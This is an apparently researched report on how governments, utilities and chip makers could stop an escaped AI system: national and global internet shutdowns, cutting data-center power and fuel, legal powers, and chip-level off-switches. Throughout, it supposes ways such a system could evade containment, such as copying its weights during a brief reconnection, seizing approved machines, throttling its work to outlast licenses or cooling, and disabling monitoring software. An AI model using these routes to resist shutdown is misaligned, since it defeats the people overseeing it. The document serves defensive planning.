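A government that knows an AI system is somewhere in its territory, but not in which buildings, could cut the whole country's links to the rest of the internet. Governments have done this to suppress protests and during wars. None is known to have done it to stop an AI system, but detailed measurements from the shutdowns in Egypt in 2011 and Iran in 2026 show how quickly a country can disconnect and what still gets through.

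### The orders and who obeyed them

Egypt's government ordered an internet shutdown on the evening of January 27, 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The four main internet providers cut off their customers almost simultaneously, according to Naharnet. Vodafone, one of the three mobile operators, said the authorities had told all three to suspend service and that Egyptian law required them to comply.

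Egyptian courts later disagreed about whether the order was lawful. In May 2011, a court fined Mubarak, his prime minister and his interior minister about $91 million in total for damaging the economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mubarak, other former Egypt officials fined $91 million for blocking cellphones, Internet* (2011). A higher court later treated the shutdown as protecting the public interest and national security.

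Iran's first shutdown of 2026 began on January 8, also during protests. The Supreme National Security Council ordered it. According to Filterwatch's *The Network Behind Iran’s Internet Shutdown* (2026), an official in the council's secretariat made the main technical decisions and the communications ministry carried them out. The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), a state company that runs the country's main international gateway, was responsible for the work. Filterwatch says the security forces treat any delay in cutting the connections as treason.

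The authorities dismissed the head of Irancell, Iran's second-largest mobile operator, for failing to carry out the order despite that threat, according to an Iranian news agency quoted in NDTV's *CEO Of Iran's 2nd Largest Telecom Firm Fired For Failing To Block* (2026).

### Withdrawn routes and discarded packets

Egypt's providers withdrew their routes, which left the rest of the internet without a path to them. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues counted 2,928 Egyptian address blocks in the world's routing tables at 20:00 UTC in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. About 240 disappeared over the next two hours. The main withdrawal began at 22:12, and roughly 2,500 more disappeared within 20 minutes. At 23:30, 176 were left.

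Iran used a different method. TIC kept announcing the country's ordinary IPv4 addresses but discarded the packets at its gateway. It had withdrawn the addresses in the newer IPv6 format several hours earlier, but these carried little traffic. Traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC (8 p.m. in Tehran) and dropped nearly 90% in half an hour, according to Cloudflare data reported by PPC Land (2026). Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, used data from the network monitoring company Kentik and found that traffic took until 18:45, about 10:15 p.m. local time, to stop almost completely. That timing fits an Iranian politician's complaint, quoted by Iran International, that the shutdown came only at 10 p.m. because some people had refused to act.

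Discarding packets lets the gateway operator choose who stays online. Madory explains that if Iran had withdrawn its IPv4 routes, the whole country would have become unreachable, as Egypt did. Instead, the authorities could give approved users full access and block everyone else. In an AI emergency, a government could use a list of approved users to keep hospitals, banks and its own response teams connected. However, an AI system would then have a reason to take over an approved machine.

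The Iranian method is harder to verify from abroad. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80% to 88% of Iran's address blocks stayed in the global routing tables throughout, about the same as on a normal day. Counting the machines that answered scans was also misleading. After each of the year's two shutdowns, the count rose to about 3.6 times normal because a device at Iran's gateway was replying for roughly three million machines that didn't exist. A country that asked a neighbor to isolate an AI system would therefore need several kinds of measurement to confirm that the neighbor had done it.

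### What stayed connected

*How Egypt shut down the internet* (Williams, 2011) reports that one of ten Egyptian providers, Noor Data Networks, seemed largely unaffected at first. Its customers included the stock exchange and large banks, which some observers guessed was why the government had spared it. Its 83 address blocks disappeared almost simultaneously on January 31. For the nearly four days before that, an AI system with access to a machine on Noor's network could have reached the whole internet.

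Some of the networks that had withdrawn their routes could still send traffic out. Dainotti and colleagues detected this from Egyptian computers infected with the Conficker worm, which kept sending packets to random foreign addresses in search of new victims. Computers in a botnet apparently lost contact with their controller. They missed the start of a coordinated scan of the internet on January 31 and joined it as soon as Egypt reconnected. A national shutdown would likewise cut off an AI agent whose model runs abroad, and the agent could resume as soon as the connection came back.

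Iran's second shutdown began on February 28, 2026, after US and Israeli attacks, and lasted 87 days. Traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level, according to Cloudflare (2026). In the deepest weeks, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found only 10,000 to 11,000 visible machines, compared with about 935,000 in early January. The operators with the most machines that stayed visible almost every day were:

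| Operator | Machines that stayed visible | Share of observed routes through Iran's gateways |
|---|---|---|
| MCCI, a mobile network | 2,484 | 100% |
| HostIran, a hosting company | 1,228 | 100% |
| ArvanCloud, a cloud provider | 1,024 | 2% |
| SabaIdea, which runs video sites | 779 | 77% |

MCCI and HostIran stayed visible even though they were behind the gateways. Almost all of ArvanCloud's machines were reachable through sites abroad, so the gateways could not block them. SabaIdea had put five of its 15 address blocks on a foreign company's network, and those stayed online while the other ten went offline. Two of the four operators rent out computing capacity, and such companies are among the most likely places for an escaped AI system to be running.

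Satellite links bypassed the gateways. Activists had smuggled in terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and some still worked in January, although Iran jammed the signal in parts of its cities.

Egypt reconnected much faster than Iran. On February 2, 2011, more than 2,500 Egyptian address blocks returned in 27 minutes. On a Friday night in January, Iran's Security Council approved ending the first shutdown, but officials said that restoring service would take time "due to technical complexities", according to Malay Mail (2026). International access came back for about 30 minutes before going off again, and traffic recovered more fully only on the following Tuesday. A half-hour lapse in a shutdown would give an AI system ample time to copy its weights abroad.

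### Why a few gateways make it easier

Egypt and Iran could disconnect quickly because few organizations handled their international traffic. Dainotti and colleagues report that most of Egypt's undersea cables led to one building, which the state telecommunications company controlled. Libya, which also shut down its internet in early 2011, had two undersea cables, both ending in Tripoli. Its dominant network was state-owned, held 12 of the country's 13 officially allocated address blocks, and withdrew all 12 within minutes.

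Iran has two gateways. TIC runs the one that carries the vast majority of the traffic, and a research institute runs the other. Other Iranian networks reach foreign sites through these gateways, so the gateway operators can cut those networks off without their cooperation. In January, the number of visible machines fell by 98.7% at the state telecommunications companies, 95.5% at commercial internet providers and 94.4% on mobile networks. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka infer from these similar and nearly simultaneous drops that the blocking happened at the gateway. Irancell's reluctance could hardly have kept its customers connected to foreign sites. It may have mattered more for communication within Iran, because the January shutdown also took down domestic networks and phone service, as Filterwatch's *Total Blackout* (2026) describes.

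Having fewer gateways makes a country easier to cut off quickly. If each company running a gateway has an independent 90% chance of acting within an hour, the same assumption as for a single data center, two companies would both meet the deadline 81% of the time. Forty would all meet it about 1.5% of the time. China also has a small number of state-controlled gateways, but in the United States many private networks carry traffic across the border.

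Cutting off the United States would also leave an AI system there with most of the world's AI computing power. National isolation makes more sense for a small country that wants to block attacks from abroad, or for one that is sure the system has not yet spread beyond its borders. Once copies are running in many countries, isolating one country achieves little, and responders would have to consider shutting down the whole internet.

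### Shutting down the whole internet

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025) looks for measures the United States could take quickly and alone against an AI system that is spreading around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He discusses shutting down the global internet through its routing, its domain names or its physical connections. In discussions of rogue AI, he told Vox, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities."

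**Routing.** The largest backbone networks, called Tier 1 networks, can reach the entire internet without paying anyone for transit, because they peer with each other for free. Vermeer expects nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if all of them withdrew their routes at once. The US government would need to control nearly all of these networks at the same time, but no official list of them exists, and most are probably based outside the United States. Vermeer also doubts withdrawing the routes would be enough, because a capable AI system might set up new ones through smaller networks and private links.

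He may even overestimate what the Tier 1 networks could achieve, because the major cloud providers can reach most of the internet without them. Copies of an AI system on those clouds could keep exchanging data unless the cloud providers also cut their own links.

**Domain names.** To look up a name such as example.org in the domain name system, a computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that its internet provider usually runs. If the resolver hasn't stored the address, it queries a root server, which directs it to the servers responsible for names ending in .org. These direct it to example.org's own name servers, which supply the address. The resolver then caches, or temporarily stores, these answers, so it rarely needs to query a root server.

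Each of the 13 root servers is a group of machines in many places, with nearly 2,000 machines in total. Twelve organizations operate them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers stopping the root servers more practical than stopping the routing. All 12 organizations could in principle agree to stop answering queries, but resolvers would continue to use their cached records, and many network administrators keep their own copies of the root servers' file. He expects most lookups to fail only after about a day.

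An AI system could keep working without the domain name system (DNS) by storing the IP addresses it needs. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem". Losing it might harm the responders more than the AI, because they depend on websites and email.

**Exchanges and cables.** Operators could also disconnect equipment at internet exchange points and where undersea cables come ashore. Databases list more than 1,000 exchanges that connect at least two networks, and in early 2025 more than 600 undersea cables were active or planned. Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement among governments.

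A more limited version would start with the busiest connections. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. He gives no calculation for this, and it is hard to reconcile with his observation that large content companies bypass public exchanges with private links and private undersea cables. Satellites and connections within each country would also remain.

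Even so, a slower internet would delay an AI system that was still copying its weights to new machines, though existing copies could keep coordinating through short messages.

Vermeer concludes that shutting down the internet could "contain, but not eradicate" a widely distributed AI system. People would still have to remove it from the machines it was running on and coordinate that work without the internet. Iran's leaders avoided this coordination problem by keeping selected users connected through the national gateway. The internet as a whole has no gateway where someone could exempt selected users, so responders would need radios, satellite phones or separate networks set up in advance. The shutdown would also disrupt power grids, finance, emergency services and military operations.

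Vermeer deliberately left local measures out of the study, including dividing up networks and cutting power to data centers. He thinks these measures are probably critical parts of a wider strategy. His pessimism about a global shutdown is therefore no reason to give up on stopping an AI system that is still confined to a few known buildings.

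## Cutting the electricity to a data center

A utility can disconnect a data center from the grid in a fraction of a second, but the computers in most data centers keep running. Batteries take over immediately, and diesel generators replace the batteries within about a minute. Cutting the grid supply stops an AI system only if the site has no backup power, the backup fails, or somebody on site switches the backup off too.

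### From the transmission line to the rack

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity to a large data center, and a substation lowers the voltage. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, these lines often run at 230 kilovolts. The utility's control room can usually open the substation's breakers, the heavy switches that interrupt the current, remotely. Large sites tend to have two or more supply lines in case one fails, so the utility has to open the breaker on each. Switching off the whole substation instead may also cut off neighboring customers.

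On site, transformers lower the voltage further, and transfer switches connect the equipment to either the grid or the generators. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the equipment running between the loss of one source and the start of the other. It then goes to the racks, usually over two separate circuits.

UPS designs differ in ways that matter to responders. *Incident Review*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, describes central battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) that each supply a large block of equipment. Other data centers put small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks themselves, which can keep the servers on for a while after somebody opens the breaker that feeds them. In a third design, a spinning flywheel drives a generator until a diesel engine starts. The site then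 typically stays on diesel until staff manually switch it back to the grid.

Some AI data centers have much less backup power. Microsoft says it left out generators and UPS systems for the AI chips at its Fairwater site in Atlanta because the local grid is reliable enough. Opening the utility's breakers would stop most of those chips almost at once. Developers can accept the risk of an outage for training runs, which resume from saved copies, so cutting grid power may work best at some of the largest sites.

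### A 100-megawatt site without the grid

Take a site that draws 100 MW, with 80 MW going to the computers and 20 MW to cooling and everything else. The battery and fuel figures below are typical of the industry, and real sites vary. If the batteries can carry the computers for five minutes, they hold

$$80 \text{ MW} \times \tfrac{5}{60} \text{ h} \approx 6.7 \text{ MWh}$$

Backup generators are typically diesel units of 2 to 3 MW each, according to *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality* (Barnes, 2025). For example, Vantage Data Centers applied to install 40 emergency generators of 2.75 MW each, 110 MW in total, at a similarly sized site in Sterling, Virginia (Virginia Department of Environmental Quality, 2026). Our site would need 37 of these, so a set of 40 would leave three spares.

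A large diesel generator burns about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so the site uses

$$100{,}000 \text{ kW} \times 0.07 \text{ gal/kWh} = 7{,}000 \text{ gallons per hour}$$

With enough fuel for 48 hours, a common target, the tanks hold 336,000 gallons.

| Time since the grid cut | What happens | Diesel burned so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Batteries carry the computers, and some cooling equipment stops | None |
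| 10 to 60 seconds | Generators start and take over, including the cooling | Very little |
| 5 minutes | The batteries would be empty if the generators had failed | About 600 gallons |
| 1 hour | The site runs normally | 7,000 gallons |
| 48 hours | The tanks run dry unless trucks have refilled them | 336,000 gallons |
| 5 days | The site depends on deliveries | 840,000 gallons |

A tanker truck carries about 7,500 gallons of fuel, so the site needs about 22 deliveries a day. Responders can also stop these deliveries, because fuel suppliers can refuse to make them and police can turn the trucks back at the gate. If the tanks are full, stopping deliveries has no effect for two days.

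A fuel blockade may take far longer to stop a small system. Suppose the operator, or an AI system with access to the controls, switches off everything except 100 AI servers that draw 1 MW between them. These could run 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model. They would need 70 gallons of diesel an hour, and the full tanks would last

$$\frac{336{,}000 \text{ gal}}{70 \text{ gal/h}} = 4{,}800 \text{ h} = 200 \text{ days}$$

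The real figure would be lower, because the servers need cooling, lightly loaded generators waste fuel, and somebody would have to move diesel between the generators' tanks. The servers could still run for weeks.

Backup power sometimes fails. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in the power demand of AI computers make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out. But a few failed generators would cut power to only some of the site's racks, and the AI system might be running on the others.

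### When northern Virginia's data centers left the grid

Data centers ran on backup power when they lost their grid connection in two recent events, according to Colgan and colleagues. In Northern Virginia alone, data centers have switched to backup power several times, sometimes for minutes and sometimes for days.

On July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of data center load moved to backup power. NERC found that the data centers' own controls had disconnected this load, not the utility's equipment. Many of these controls count disturbances and, typically after three in a minute, switch the site to backup until staff reconnect it manually. As a result, about 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

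*Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the lost load was spread across about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, with individual losses of 2 to 85 MW. A utility that wanted to disconnect data centers across the region would therefore have to open dozens of separate connections.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when part of another 230 kV line pulled loose. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the timeline from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, and Dominion, the local utility. The line failed at 7:56:09 a.m., and 24 seconds later 2,970 MW of data center load had left the grid. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave about a minute later. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such transfer it has experienced. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

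Anyone who orders several large sites off the grid should warn the grid operator first. In the 2026 event, demand in Dominion's area fell by 22% in about a minute, and PJM had to reduce generation quickly to match. Operators coped, but if a government disconnected many sites without notice, the rise in voltage could cause other sites to switch to backup power as well.

In the 2024 and 2026 events, most of the sites could return to grid power whenever their owners chose. A fire at a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 was closer to a deliberate power cut, because the data centers that depended on the substation had no grid supply. They used backup power for "several days" in late June and early July, according to the state environment department, quoted by The BayNet. A county supervisor told Inside Climate News that diesel generators had to run for four or five days (*Virginia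 Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*). Trucks probably refilled at least some of the fuel tanks during that time.

Long runs like this are rare, and operators have less experience with them. A report by Virginia's legislative research staff, cited by Inside Climate News, found that most operators had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours. A Vantage site in Sterling ran its generators for nearly 24 hours after a power failure in July 2026, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*.

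### Stops inside the building

People on site can stop the computers much faster than the utility can, because they can reach the equipment that comes after the batteries and generators.

| Stop | Who has access | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power-off control | Anyone allowed into the computer room | Seconds per room | Many buildings don't have one |
| Opening breakers by hand | The building's electrical staff | Minutes | Batteries in the racks may keep servers on |
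| Unplugging a rack | The owner's technicians, or building staff on their behalf | About a minute per rack | Responders must know which rack |
| Stopping the cooling | The building's engineers | Minutes | Lightly used servers may keep running |

**The emergency power-off control** is usually a covered button near the exit of a computer room, and it exists mainly to protect firefighters. Pressing it cuts the room's equipment off from the grid, the generators and the central batteries all at once, and normally stops the room's cooling too. The US electrical code requires this disconnect only in rooms wired under special rules for computer equipment. Many owners follow the ordinary rules instead and leave the button out, because people have pressed such buttons by accident and caused expensive outages.

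Opening breakers by hand takes longer but can cover a whole building. If the 80 MW of computers in the example get their power through central UPS units of 2 to 5 MW, staff have to shut off between 16 and 40 units. Trained electricians need to do this, because an electrical arc from a high-power breaker can kill. Manual breakers still work if the AI system has taken over the building's management software.

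Staff also have to stop the generators. Each one normally has its own emergency stop, and a central control panel can usually stop them all. If staff switch the generators from automatic to off before the utility opens its breakers, the site loses power when the batteries run out, about five minutes after the breakers open. If the utility acts first, the generators start and the AI system may detect that something is wrong.

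Anyone able to disable the generators could probably also open the building's main breakers, so the utility's help is hardly necessary if the operator cooperates. But the utility can lock its own breakers open, which prevents anyone inside from restoring the grid supply later.

If a suspected system is running on known hardware, unplugging individual racks is the most selective option. A technician has to disconnect both power circuits and any battery in the rack. This would be slow for a whole site. A modern rack of AI chips can draw 120 kW, so 80 MW feeds about 670 racks, and ten technicians each taking a minute per rack would need a little over an hour. In a colocation building, the tenant's staff have keys to their own cage, while the landlord's staff control the electrical rooms and can cut the cage's power from there.

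Loss of cooling stops the machines indirectly. Chips slow down when they get too hot and then switch themselves off to avoid damage. Suppose a 120 kW rack shares 100 kilograms of cooling water, and pumps keep the water moving but nothing removes its heat. It takes 4.2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius, so the temperature rises by

$$\frac{120 \text{ kJ/s}}{100 \text{ kg} \times 4.2 \text{ kJ/(kg °C)}} \approx 0.29 \text{ °C per second}$$

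The water would heat up by 30 °C in under two minutes. At a tenth of the power, the same rise would take 17 minutes, and enough heat might escape into the room for the servers to keep running. An AI system could therefore keep running through a cooling failure by doing less work. Building engineers can often stop the cooling from a control room, but they use networked software that an AI system might also reach.

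All of these stops depend on people who have permission to enter the building. Police with legal grounds can enter without the owner's help, but they would still need someone who knows which breaker feeds which room.

### Power plants on the site

A utility can't shut down a data center by cutting grid power if the site has its own power plant. Batteries and diesel can keep a site running for days, but an on-site gas plant can run for as long as it receives gas. In *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks*, Owens and Bazilian (2026) expect a meaningful share of new data center capacity to be partly or fully self-supplied by the end of the decade. Better Data Center Project puts the on-site gas share of Anthropic's contracted capacity at about a quarter.

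The Vantage application in Sterling also covered eight gas turbines, each able to burn fuel with a heat content of 161 million British thermal units per hour, or about 47 MW. If the turbines turn 35% of that heat into electricity, a reasonable figure for their type, they produce

$$8 \times 47 \text{ MW} \times 0.35 \approx 130 \text{ MW}$$

This is more than the 110 MW from the 40 diesel generators, so a site of that size could run without the grid and still have backup power.

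xAI, now SpaceXAI, made on-site gas turbines famous in Memphis. When it opened its first data center there in 2024, the grid connection was too small, so it brought in turbines on trailers. In 2025 an environmental group counted 35 of them, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. The county later issued a permit for 15 turbines with a total of 247 MW. For its larger site, Colossus 2, the company put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A Tennessee official who wanted to stop that power plant would need Mississippi's help.

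The lawsuit over the turbines shows how hard it can be to switch off such a plant even for ordinary reasons. In April 2026, the Southern Environmental Law Center, Earthjustice and the civil rights group NAACP sued, arguing that xAI lacked the necessary permits (Techdirt, *Trump DOJ Trying To Protect Musk From Lawsuit*, 2026). In June, the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. The Defense Department called the data center critical to national security and revealed that xAI's model Grok had been used to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war (DiGangi, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, 2026). The government might therefore hesitate to shut down the site in an emergency, or disagree internally about whether to.

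On-site gas plants create a new chokepoint at the pipeline. Most sites store little or no gas, so the turbines stop soon after the pipeline company closes the valve, unless they can also burn diesel. The batteries and diesel generators would then take over, as they do after a grid failure. The pipeline company would face much the same legal questions as an electric utility.

The move off the grid may also be smaller than planned. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors know too little about how reliable these sites are and could refuse to finance them. More high-profile failures could push developers back toward the grid.

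### Why US officials can't order a quick power cut

Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's grid power quickly. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts, and a grid disconnection is "at best a weak backstop". The white paper lists five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the agent's hardware, backup power that keeps the agent running, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

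The default in US electricity law is that customers get power, and a utility needs a reason to cut them off. Many states let a utility disconnect a customer without notice if there is a dangerous electrical condition, such as damaged wiring. But an AI agent running in a data center could attack a hospital in another state without creating any such condition. According to Heatmap News's account of the white paper, the rules don't account for the possibility that autonomous activity in a computing facility could affect people thousands of miles away.

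In the white paper's example, an agent runs on leased colocation capacity. The utility's customer is normally the building's owner, while the firm that deployed the agent is a tenant. The utility can't cut off that tenant alone, and if it disconnects the building, every other tenant moves to backup power along with the agent. A court order to the landlord would be narrower and more effective than one to the utility, because the landlord can cut off the firm's cage alone.

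The legal finding applies only to a forced shutdown. An operator that wants to stop its own machines doesn't need anyone's permission. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system, because officials facing a threat to civilization might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In that moderate case, a utility manager who got an urgent call from an official could physically open the breakers, but would have to weigh the risk of being sued if the alarm was false.

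Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. A law naming an official who could order a shutdown would reduce the delay, but a data center's backup generators would still start when grid power was cut.

### Rules for electricity shortages

Officials already have powers over large electricity customers, but those powers exist to prevent blackouts. A data center that switches to diesel generators relieves the grid as much as one that turns its computers off, so the rules achieve their purpose whether or not the computers stop.

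Texas has the rule that looks most like a power switch for AI. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers customers with a demand of 75 MW or more. Those that connect to the transmission grid after 2025 must have equipment that allows the utility to cut their supply when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency power cuts. Before a shortage reaches that point, ERCOT can require certain large customers with backup generators to run them or reduce their demand. The disconnection equipment would work just as well in an AI emergency, but the law provides for its use only during an electricity shortage. A disconnected data center can also keep computing if it has its own generators.

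The federal government has treated data centers' backup generators as spare power plants. During a heat wave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their generators so that residents would have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). That weekend, the data center company Digital Realty ran diesel generators in Ashburn, Virginia, as part of a PJM program to reduce demand (Business Insider, *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center*). The department went further in October with an emergency order that allowed the electricity distributor to direct large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

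The Energy Department's main emergency authority over electricity comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The section covers shortages, sudden increases in demand, and emergencies due to "other causes", which might be broad enough to include an escaped AI system. But it authorizes orders for the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity. The government would have to argue that this includes an order to stop delivering power to one customer, and the customer would probably challenge the order in court.

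Regulators disagree about how much to ask of data centers even during shortages. In October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected a plan to give data centers more responsibility when the grid runs short, according to *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026). That plan also dealt with saving electricity, so approving it would have done little for an AI emergency.

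Officials often don't know which data centers are running on generators. After the Energy Department let data centers in PJM's area rely on their generators during a winter storm in early 2026, Virginia's environment department couldn't tell how many had done so. Owners don't have to report it, a spokesperson said in e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. In an emergency, the state would have trouble telling which disconnected sites had lost power and which were running on diesel.

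New reliability standards could at least help officials find out whom to call. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable rules for data centers and other large computing sites by December 31. Under NERC's draft, the owners and operators of sites that draw at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kV or more would have to register, according to Wharton. The register would not cover smaller sites, where an escaped system could also run. The first rules are expected to cover grid connections and technical data. Requirements to stay connected during brief voltage dips should follow in 2027, so fewer data centers would switch to backup power by accident.

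## Off-switches built into AI chips

An off-switch inside AI chips could stop machines that nobody can find, including smuggled ones. No company appears to sell an AI chip with such a switch. Nvidia offers a way to check where its chips are, which people often confuse with an off-switch when they argue about "kill switches".

A location check shows roughly where a chip is but can't stop it. A renewable license lets a chip run for a limited time, then stops it unless an authority has renewed the license. This license is separate from the export license that a seller may need. A direct command stops the chip as soon as it arrives.

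| Mechanism | If the chip's connection fails | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip keeps running, and its location becomes uncertain | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Renewable license | The chip stops when its license runs out | Published designs, no known product |
| Direct command | The chip keeps running | Nvidia says its GPUs have no such feature |

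A direct command is the fastest of these off-switches when it gets through, but it can't reach a chip that is kept offline. For this reason, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose a license, without which the chip stops working. Engineers call this kind of device a dead man's switch, after the control that brakes a train when the driver lets go.

### Checking where a chip is

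A location check can rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key stored inside, which proves which chip is answering, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip can be at most

$$\frac{300{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times 0.001 \text{ s}}{2} = 150 \text{ km}$$

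away. The true distance is usually shorter, because signals are slower in fiber and rarely take a straight path. Replies to several servers narrow the location further. An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting the private key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

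CSET, the Georgetown center, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 1,250 square miles. This is accurate enough for export controls, since Senator Elizabeth Warren wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as Faisal reports. In an emergency, responders could use it to work out which government to call, but they couldn't identify the building that holds the chips.

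Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025) described monitoring software that Nvidia announced as an optional service in December 2025. Nvidia now offers it for free as Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on each server that sends data on power use, temperature, errors and how hard the chips are working to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia also checks, daily or on demand, that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older H100 and H200. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool assesses location from server data and communication delays.

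On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States, but it gave no start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool's records feed Commerce Department audits, and that the announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over chips that had reached China. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

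Coverage is still small. Even if each of the 100,000 GPUs were as fast as three H100s, they would total 300,000 H100e, or 1.5% of the 20 million that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

When it announced the service, Nvidia said the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations". The software might still help responders find an AI system, because its records could show chips under heavy load when their owner thinks they are idle. But it runs on the server, so an AI system that controlled the server could switch the software off. Responders would therefore have to treat a server that stopped reporting as a warning sign.

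### How a license would stop a chip

In Petrie's design, each AI chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each one works independently:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to an authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each nonce with a private key. The signed nonce is the license.
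4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

An owner can't reuse an old license, because the block will have generated a new nonce. Each nonce is 128 bits long. If a million chips with a thousand blocks each renewed twice a day for five years, they would use about 3.65 trillion nonces. The chance that a new one matches any of these is

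$$\frac{3.65 \times 10^{12}}{2^{128}} \approx 10^{-26}$$

Petrie gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but at this size it makes no practical difference.

The allowance counts operations instead of hours, so a chip running at a tenth of its normal speed can make one day's allowance last ten days. The authority can limit how much more computing an AI system does, but a system that detected its licenses weren't being renewed could slow down to keep running longer.

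The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. If the authority has stopped signing licenses, responders can stop a server's chips by briefly cutting its power, and the chips will not run again until the authority resumes signing. Responders would have to cut the power between the backup batteries and the server. The drawback is that after an ordinary power failure, none of the site's chips could restart without new licenses.

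Petrie would have each block perform a simple task the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. If even part of the chip stops doing its job, the results of the whole computation are wrong. An attacker would have to get around thousands of separate blocks without damaging the tasks they perform, whereas a single successful attack is usually enough to defeat a computer system's defenses.

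The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures, and an H100 has 80 billion. For 10,000 blocks, the share is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%$$

Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block in one chip, so that a flaw in one kind doesn't unlock the rest. Some blocks would use other forms of cryptography, in case quantum computers break the main one, and some would use none.

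Petrie reports no prototype or test results. The size estimate is based on published designs for the individual circuits, which are decent evidence that the blocks would fit on the chip but no evidence that they would withstand a determined attack. He acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty one could stop a legitimate user's work.

His security goal also differs from what an AI emergency would require. The design is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a covert project with a budget of about $1 billion. Unlocking chips one by one in a laboratory would be too slow for such a project, but eight chips are enough to run a trillion-parameter model. An escaped system would still need human helpers with specialized equipment and physical access to the chips.

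### Lost keys, stolen keys and a cut connection

The authority's private key would be the most sensitive part of the scheme. If an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could sign licenses and the chips would become permanently useless. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, and storing and using the key in hardware security modules, devices that can sign with a key without revealing it.

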